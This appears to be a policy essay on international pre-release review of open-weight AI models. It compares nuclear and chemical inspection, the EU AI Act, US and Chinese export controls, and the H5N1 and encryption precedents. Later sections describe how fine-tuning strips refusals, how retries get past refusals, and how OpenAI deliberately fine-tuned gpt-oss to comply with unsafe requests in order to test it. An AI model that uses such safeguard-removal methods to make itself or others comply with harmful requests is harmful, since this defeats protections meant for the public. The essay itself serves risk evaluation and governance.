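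The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks member countries' declarations through routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors can start one within 12 hours of notice, and the inspected country cannot refuse.

A release review could use graded scrutiny, with fuller tests for models more likely to be dangerous. A chemist can look up a substance on a list, but reviewers would have to do some testing before they knew how much scrutiny a model needed. Training compute could serve as a rough first guide.

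Challenge inspections would be useful before publication. If one Party suspected that a developer in another Party's territory had submitted a weakened version of its model, inspectors could compare the files on the developer's computers with those under review.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the closest parallel in the OPCW's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. It compares these ingredients to the computing power used to train a model. That comparison supports a cap on training more than a review before release, because it concerns the inputs to production rather than what happens to the product.

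Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention and did not cooperate fully with inspectors, so other members suspended some of its rights. A similar penalty might deter a government from letting its developers skip a release review.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes one authority, the European Commission, responsible across the union for supervising general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. As Gomes explains, the Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. The Commission can also place models below this threshold in the systemic-risk category, on grounds such as their abilities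 or number of users.

The Act exempts developers who publish weights under a free and open licence from most of the technical documentation that developers of closed models must prepare, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

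The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an online connection or more direct access, including to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

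Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which may be before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, this information is especially important for planned open releases because compliance is harder to secure afterwards. However, the developer does not have to wait for a reply, since the Act sets no review period and does not require the Commission's consent to publish. If the Commission objects later, it can have the official download page taken down, but it cannot recall copies already made.

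The EU AI Act shows that a body above national governments can have the legal right to examine a private company's model and impose fines large enough to matter. A treaty could adopt these powers and require developers to wait for a verdict before release. It would also need lower thresholds. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so every new model permitted under the cap would fall below that level. The Commission could examine the most dangerous of these models only by designating them individually or by using its general powers to check compliance.

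Gomes also points out that someone who makes a major modification to a model can take on a developer's duties under the Act, but the fine-tuning that removes safety training is usually far too small to count. A release review would face the same problem, so reviewers would have to consider what others could easily turn a model into as well as how it behaved when submitted.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

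Many researchers doubt that nuclear inspection has much to teach AI governance. The most serious objection is that AI capabilities are harder to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but that AI capabilities offer nothing similar to count. It adds that someone verifying a model's capabilities has to match them, whereas a nuclear inspector does not have to match the abilities of what they inspect. Unless supporters of an "IAEA for AI" solve this problem, they will create a body with the agency's structure but no comparable way to verify what it inspects.

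Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who argue that the nuclear field has no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general and improvable capability to the public. IAEA safeguards are designed to catch a government diverting material under its own control, whereas the harm from an open-weight model comes after release, when people outside the company misuse it.

Defenders of the comparison mostly point to hardware. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the largest training runs need expensive and visible infrastructure. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Mauricio Baker's similar argument that AI verification could become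 as manageable as past nuclear verification if it focused on things like chips and governments developed the methods early.

This is a good answer for enforcing a training cap but a weaker one for reviewing releases. Belfield was writing about runs of around 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap. At the chip speeds in MIRI's draft, about 400 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in a month. Inspectors could still find and monitor a cluster of that size, but they could not learn from counting its chips whether the finished model could help someone make a virus.

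Belfield's own plan treats release separately. Like the scheme from Trager and colleagues, it would certify countries. An international agency would monitor national regulators, who could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The IAEA also relies on national authorities. Its model agreement requires each government to run its own accounting system for nuclear material, which inspectors use but check with independent measurements. A review body could similarly check national institutes' work by repeating some of their tests.

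In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) argues that critics of the IAEA comparison often reject it at the level of whole organisations, citing broad differences in technology or enforcement, without asking which of the agency's tools might work on their own. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She examines 24 tools the agency uses in state evaluation, its roughly yearly assessment of whether each country is keeping its commitments. The IAEA compares what a government reports, what inspectors find and what other sources reveal, so a false statement in one source may conflict with evidence from another.

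For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in model development or computing hardware. She considered how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who might want to use it and how soon they could start. Her assessments are one researcher's judgements, not results from a field trial. She discusses three tools in detail.

She rates a public database of AI developments as highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from governments or companies. It could help release review staff notice planned launches and models that developers had failed to submit.

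Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Countries can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding information such as known misuse and participation in outside audits. This could give reviewers a head start, but a developer with something to hide could leave it out.

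The lowest of the three ratings is for a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that plants must provide. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely in the short term, because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report. A binding release review would also need a body with that kind of authority, and companies would have to give it something more sensitive than a list of equipment.

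Krawec is right that some of the IAEA's tools could work even if others do not. Early declarations, overlapping sources of evidence and independent checks on national authorities would all be useful in a release review. But none of the three tools she discusses in detail measures what a model can do, so they do not resolve the objection about measurement.

That objection is partly too strong, because testers can recognise some of a model's successes without being as capable as the model. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, they could see how far a model had got through a simulated network even if they could not have broken in themselves. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Nuclear inspectors who find nothing missing can say how likely their check was to detect a theft of a given size,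 but reviewers who find nothing dangerous in a model have no comparable figure.

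## What export licensing and publication controls show

Export licensing is the closest existing practice to a binding release review, because a company that needs a licence must wait for permission before it ships a product. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable power to stop a government from starting a reactor. Governments also require licences for exporting technical knowledge, but they have almost never required them for publishing it. An American company, for example, may need a licence to email a design to one foreign customer but not to post the same design on a public website.

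### How a licence works and why publication escapes it

Most American controls on products with both civilian and military uses come under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. An exporter first checks whether its product matches an entry on the department's control list. Whether it needs a licence then depends on the entry, the destination, the customer and the intended use. If the exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments, such as Defense and State. Officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the product to anyone else.

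BIS can also require a licence without adding an item to its control list. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export controls also apply to transfers within the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident.

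The regulations do not apply to technology and software that is already published, meaning that the public can freely obtain it and share it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because officials judge an application by who will receive the product and what they will do with it, and a developer who publishes weights cannot tell them either.

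The government can narrow the exclusion. Since 2020 the regulations have covered computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if someone posts them online. Officials could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but they would need a way to decide which models were dangerous.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but exempted open-weight models of any size. Officials judged at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each advance in open models would have loosened the control on closed weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply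 with it. The withdrawal also removed the list entry for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review.

The lawyer Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce the danger from open models, but only at the right chokepoints. A release review would take place at the last chokepoint where the developer still has the only copy of the model.

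### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The first American export control on a working AI model applied to a company that does not publish its weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's two most powerful models. The requirement applied both abroad and inside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

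According to Rozenshtein, the two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

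Anthropic was in effect arguing that its model added little marginal risk. An independent laboratory could have tested that claim by giving the same tasks to Fable, GPT-5.5 and the best open models. Instead, the department that imposed the restriction also judged whether the evidence justified it. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the decision was based on safety or politics.

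The legal basis was also weak. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review found that it relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not specify which military uses the models made possible.

A deeper legal question was whether prompting a hosted model and reading its reply counts as receiving an export at all. The user never sees the weights or source code, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, that argument is unlikely to succeed, because the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. In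 January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly allow such controls.

Rozenshtein considers model weights a much better fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A licence requirement could therefore stop Anthropic from sending its weights to a foreign company. But if Anthropic had published the weights before the letter arrived, the regulations probably wouldn't have covered them, because they exclude published technology. American export law gives officials very little power over open models, which nobody can switch off, though it gives them some over closed models, which their developers can switch off.

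One affected company sued on 23 June. Three days later, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted an analyst who described the whole industry as "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre reported the withdrawal, so the controls lasted less than a month.

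Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay saying the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also called for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants such a power, Congress will have to create it, with meaningful standards and a defined procedure. A treaty would need both too, since developers would be even less willing to trust unexplained decisions from foreign officials.

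### China's draft rules and the first registrations

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open models at almost exactly the same time as the US government ordered restrictions on a closed Anthropic model, according to *Open or Closed*, a programme from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR). The Chinese government was also beginning to worry about such releases. In July, Reuters reported that its commerce ministry had discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute. The strictest was a bar on public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

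Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that China could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but fear of political dissent is unlikely to, because the state already monitors domestic internet use closely.

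On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, software agents and computing clusters. The catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of restricted ones. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that other laws, rather than the catalogue, cover how officials review applications to export restricted items.

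The main text of the announcement gives no size thresholds and leaves the technical details to an annex. According to Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but meets the ranking condition.

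A model's training data could also bring it under the rules, whatever its size. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

Chinese officials, like the Biden administration, gave open publication special treatment. The ministry's announcement excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A spokesperson told Xinhua that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and other simplified procedures, so in most cases a company could release a model as soon as it had reported the release. Access through an app or a programming interface would not count as a technology export. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count, although a company using its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence.

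Under this rule, a Chinese company might have to wait for an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, while a company publishing similar weights worldwide would get a licence automatically. This makes sense if the main aim is to keep Chinese companies from quietly transferring valuable technology to a foreign rival, but it makes little sense as protection against misuse, because published weights reach far more potential attackers.

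Commercial worries influenced the draft. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. But the commerce ministry also gave safety reasons. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's concern that attackers could use AI to write malicious code and break into sensitive systems. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating such code, and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

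The automatic licences probably would not help a developer whose model was on the banned list. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, said companies could apply to export restricted technology but could not export banned technology. If officials applied that principle to open releases, publishing a model trained on core data would be illegal. The draft therefore includes something like a veto, but its clearest trigger is the training data, not the result of a capability test.

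The registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the requirement also covered exports already under way. On the registration form, companies mainly give the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Officials would learn from these details that a release was coming, but not what the model could do.

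The first reported registrations came within a week. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The post mentions only registration, and does not say that anyone tested the models or could have refused them. ChinaTechNews.com's headline, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), nevertheless suggests approval. Neither company immediately confirmed the account when Reuters asked.

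Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, and no announcement of their adoption is known. The temporary registration system remains in force until the revised catalogue takes effect.

CNAS's October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treated the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open models. The automatic licences suggest otherwise for now. But registration gives the government advance notice of major releases, and officials could later use the same system to make developers wait for a decision. Countries that rely on Chinese open models would then depend on Beijing's permission for each new version, though they could keep using versions they had already downloaded.

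Yuyuan Tantian also argues that testing a leading model for dangerous abilities takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train it, so governments and research institutes that could never build such a model may still be able to examine it. Supporters of an international review could use this argument, since a review body could then recruit testers from many countries instead of relying on the two that lead in AI. Before release, though, those testers would still depend on the developer for access.

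### The bird flu papers

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous findings secret without any government order. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld nuclear research around 1940 because they feared Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb. One unpublished paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. An informal agreement was easier to keep because few laboratories were doing such work.

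A more recent case involved formal reviewers in two countries. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The American government, which had helped fund the research, asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to examine both papers before publication.

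In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could only advise, but the journals held the papers back. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a further delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the details only with the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

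Fouchier still could not publish, because the Dutch government regarded sending the full manuscript to an American journal as an export of controlled technology and demanded a licence. He applied under protest and received one in late April. American rules exempt most university research intended for publication, so Kawaoka faced no such demand. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

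Erasmus Medical Center later challenged the Dutch demand in court. European export rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but a district court decided in 2013 that neither exemption applied to the paper. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without ruling on whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

The Dutch government found that export law could apply to a paper before it was published, while its author was sending the manuscript to a journal. Model weights are also not yet public when a developer is preparing to upload them, so a government could require a licence for that step even if its law exempts everything already published. But the Dutch manuscript had a foreign recipient, the journal's office in Washington. A developer who uploads weights to a server in their own country may not be sending them to anyone in particular, so a treaty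 would do better to regulate publication itself.

The case is less encouraging about partial release. The advisory board first proposed publishing the conclusions and restricting the methods, an approach similar to the tiered access that Özcan and colleagues propose for AI models. It failed because no system for controlled sharing existed. A review body that wanted to offer restricted access would have to set up such a system before the first disputed model arrived. The divided vote on Fouchier's paper also suggests that experts with the same evidence will sometimes disagree about whether publication is safe.

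### Encryption and the objection to prior restraint

In the early 1990s, the American government classed much encryption software, which hides the contents of messages, as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its human-readable source code. The export rules required him to get a licence first. He sued, arguing that source code was a form of academic expression and that the government could not require him to get permission before publishing it.

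A district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that software could be speech. An appeals court also ruled for him in 1999, but limited its reasoning to source code, excluding object code, the version a computer runs. It later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Mark and Scher note that the case never became binding precedent.

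By then the controls were also failing in practice. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption themselves, and the rules on exporting American code were easy to get around. The rules covered software on a disk but not in a printed book, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer.

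In January 2000 the Commerce Department replaced licensing with notification for publicly available encryption source code. A programmer could put the code online without waiting for approval, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they published it. This change reduced the government's power from a veto to the weakest of the powers available to a review body. In 2021 the department dropped the notification requirement for most standard encryption.

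Model weights may be easier to control than encryption was. One skilled programmer could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, while a training run near MIRI's cap needs hundreds of advanced chips. A treaty covering most of the countries with such chips would also leave fewer foreign developers outside its rules. But smaller models need much less computing power, and a review of all of them would have the same problems as the encryption rules.

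Even a practical review would face the constitutional objection. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If publishing model weights is speech, a law requiring a review body's permission would be a prior restraint, and an American court could strike it down even if the treaty required it.

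Mark, a lawyer, and Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, think such a law could survive. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The distinction in Bernstein's case supports their argument, since weights, like object code, mainly control what a computer does, and people cannot read them to learn an idea. But no court has settled the question, and at least one company challenging the Anthropic order has argued that AI models count as informational material.

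Mark and Scher's second argument applies even if publishing weights is speech. They expect courts to treat an approval scheme as an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has proper procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The censor had to decide quickly, and could keep a film banned only by going to court and proving that it was not protected speech. Applied to AI, these rules would make it hard to refuse a release merely because the developer had not proved the model safe. Reviewers would need evidence of danger and would have to defend it before an American judge.

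Secret tests would complicate that defence. An international body might not want to show a domestic court its test questions or another country's intelligence, yet a judge could hardly uphold a refusal without knowing the grounds for it. To solve this, American officials could make the final decision using the body's findings, so that the developer could challenge that decision under ordinary American procedure. But the review would then be binding only as far as American courts agreed.

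MIRI's ban on publishing prohibited research would be more vulnerable in American courts than a review limited to weights. Mark and Scher regard a ban on publishing academic AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a judge accepted a similar argument from the government and barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. About six months later a newspaper published much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

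American officials could not create an approval scheme on their own either. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise policies of great economic and political importance, so Mark and Scher think a new statute would be needed. They also warn that the normal federal rulemaking process may be too slow for AI. A treaty with fixed test methods would soon be out of date unless the statute let officials adopt the review body's updates quickly.

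### What national licensing lacks

Governments that license exports already cooperate on what to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996, maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use technologies, which exempt technology in the public domain. Its 42 member states include the United States and Russia but not China. Each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell each other about some refusals, but none can overrule another's approval.

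For a release review, Parties would need to agree on a common list of the abilities that make a model too dangerous to publish, and on which tests would reveal them. Wassenaar's members, by contrast, can describe a machine tool by its precision. The compute limits in China's draft and in the American rule of January 2025 would help little under MIRI's cap, because the cap is a hundred times lower.

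Even if countries agreed on a list, they would still have to decide who should apply it. An export office protects its own government's interests, including commercial ones. The Commerce Department was itself a party to the dispute with Anthropic, and China's draft rules guard against the loss of valuable technology as well as misuse. If either country's officials reviewed foreign models, developers would suspect the officials of delaying competitors. Yuyuan Tantian describes China's standards as objective and non-discriminatory and hopes that multilateral organisations will recognise them. But other countries would then be accepting rules that China had written for its own purposes. A review body could earn more trust by using testers from several countries and publishing the reasons for its decisions.

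Parties would also have to honour each other's refusals. The Netherlands demanded a licence for Fouchier's paper after an American board had approved publication, so one country's clearance did not bind another. With open weights, the greater danger is that a single government allows publication and so makes the model available everywhere, even in countries that would have refused it. A developer might also respond to a refusal by moving to a more lenient country, much as Manus moved to Singapore before its sale. To prevent this, a treaty would have to apply a refusal to the model itself, wherever its developer went, and oblige every Party to enforce it.

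## How a model would be tested before its weights are published

Most of the methods for reviewing an open-weight model before release already exist, though no treaty draft or institute has set out a procedure. National institutes test models for dangerous abilities, and in 2025 OpenAI tried to make one of its open models more dangerous before deciding whether to publish it. A review body could do both. The main change would be requiring the developer to keep the weights private until the reviewers finished.

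### From submission to verdict

A review would begin when the developer gave the reviewers access, on secure hardware, to the exact files it planned to publish. The developer would also supply the software and settings needed to run the model, a description of its training, and the results of its own tests. Reviewers who ran the model badly would underestimate its abilities, and even small settings can matter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests.

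To rule out such mistakes, CAISI repeated some of Z.ai's published tests and checked that the scores matched. A review body could start the same way. It should also choose its tests, and decide which scores would count as dangerous, before it sees any results. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its tests in advance so that the results could not influence the choice.

The reviewers would then run their capability evaluations. Some consist of written questions, such as what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Others give the model a computer terminal and a practice network to attack. The reviewers would then modify the model as an attacker might and repeat the tests. Finally, they would compare the best results from either version with the danger levels they had set and with what existing open models can do.

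The testers' report would give a result and margin of error for each ability. It would also describe how hard they had tried to elicit that ability, including the number of attempts and the amount of fine-tuning, so that other laboratories could repeat the tests if the model was published.

Some developers are already considering similar steps. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote a joint framework for open models near the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. It recommends extra precautions at lower test scores for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can do so little about an open model after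 releasing it.

The framework leaves out loss of human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. A review body under MIRI's treaty would probably want to test for it anyway, since the treaty exists to prevent superintelligence.

### Why refusals and filters count for little

Developers of closed models often report how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how well filters catch the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither figure means much for an open model. Filters are separate programs, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their refusals. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to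 make the work expensive.

Refusals are inconsistent even in an unmodified model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI's testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

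When a model is tested, a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a set of long questions about creating biological threats in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The version trained for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the estimated level for human experts, about 20 per cent. Reviewers who tested only the release version would have concluded that the model had no ability in an area where it could outperform experts.

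A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. This safeguard may still work after the weights are published, but results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. A review body should therefore judge a filtered model by its test results and give no credit for the filtering itself.

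### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company wanted to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. They imagined a skilled attacker with specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could substantially improve an existing model but could not train a comparable one from scratch.

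The team then modified the model as an attacker might. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. It then trained one version further in biology, including practice at searching the web, and another in cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of risk in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team compared its modified models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. It also compared the biology version with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

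The modified biology model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on the team's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it for that task. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests at least one other open model came close.

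Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking problems did not fix. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks unaided. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

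Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already possible. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the modified models did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights.

The comparison was uneven because the team fine-tuned its own model, gpt-oss, but not the rival models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it probably was, so the finding that it added little is more convincing. The estimate of its absolute ability is less reliable because the training sets were small, the software tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A review body could make fairer comparisons by fine-tuning each leading open model once and reusing the results in later reviews.

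### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the team for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

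METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and described how narrow its task was. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR also did not have to consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that retrained the model extensively for legitimate work and then published the result.

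METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High risk. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. METR could therefore help improve the tests but could not check whether the scores were low enough to justify the decision. In a treaty review, the body would have to set the thresholds, since a developer that set its own thresholds could decide the outcome.

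*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's study was unusually thorough for an open release, but a developer that skipped such work faced no penalty.

OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had asked outsiders to review its experiments instead of repeating them because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the necessary equipment and expertise. Yuyuan Tantian argues that many countries could test leading models because testing needs far fewer chips than training. This holds for ordinary tests, but testing that seriously tries to make a model more dangerous takes a training team and many more chips.

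A review body could use MIRI's draft treaty to decide how much fine-tuning to try. Reviewers should assume that attackers can use at least 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would not require them to report. Sixteen H100 chips could do that in a week, or about 2,700 chip-hours, for $5,400 at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. At the same price, OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could buy 500,000 chip-hours for $1 million, enough for almost 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly twice the treaty's training cap, so the attacker's run would be illegal, as would a full simulation of it unless the treaty made an exception for reviewers. The body could test every model with 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning and save heavier fine-tuning for those that came close to a danger level.

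### What the national institutes have measured

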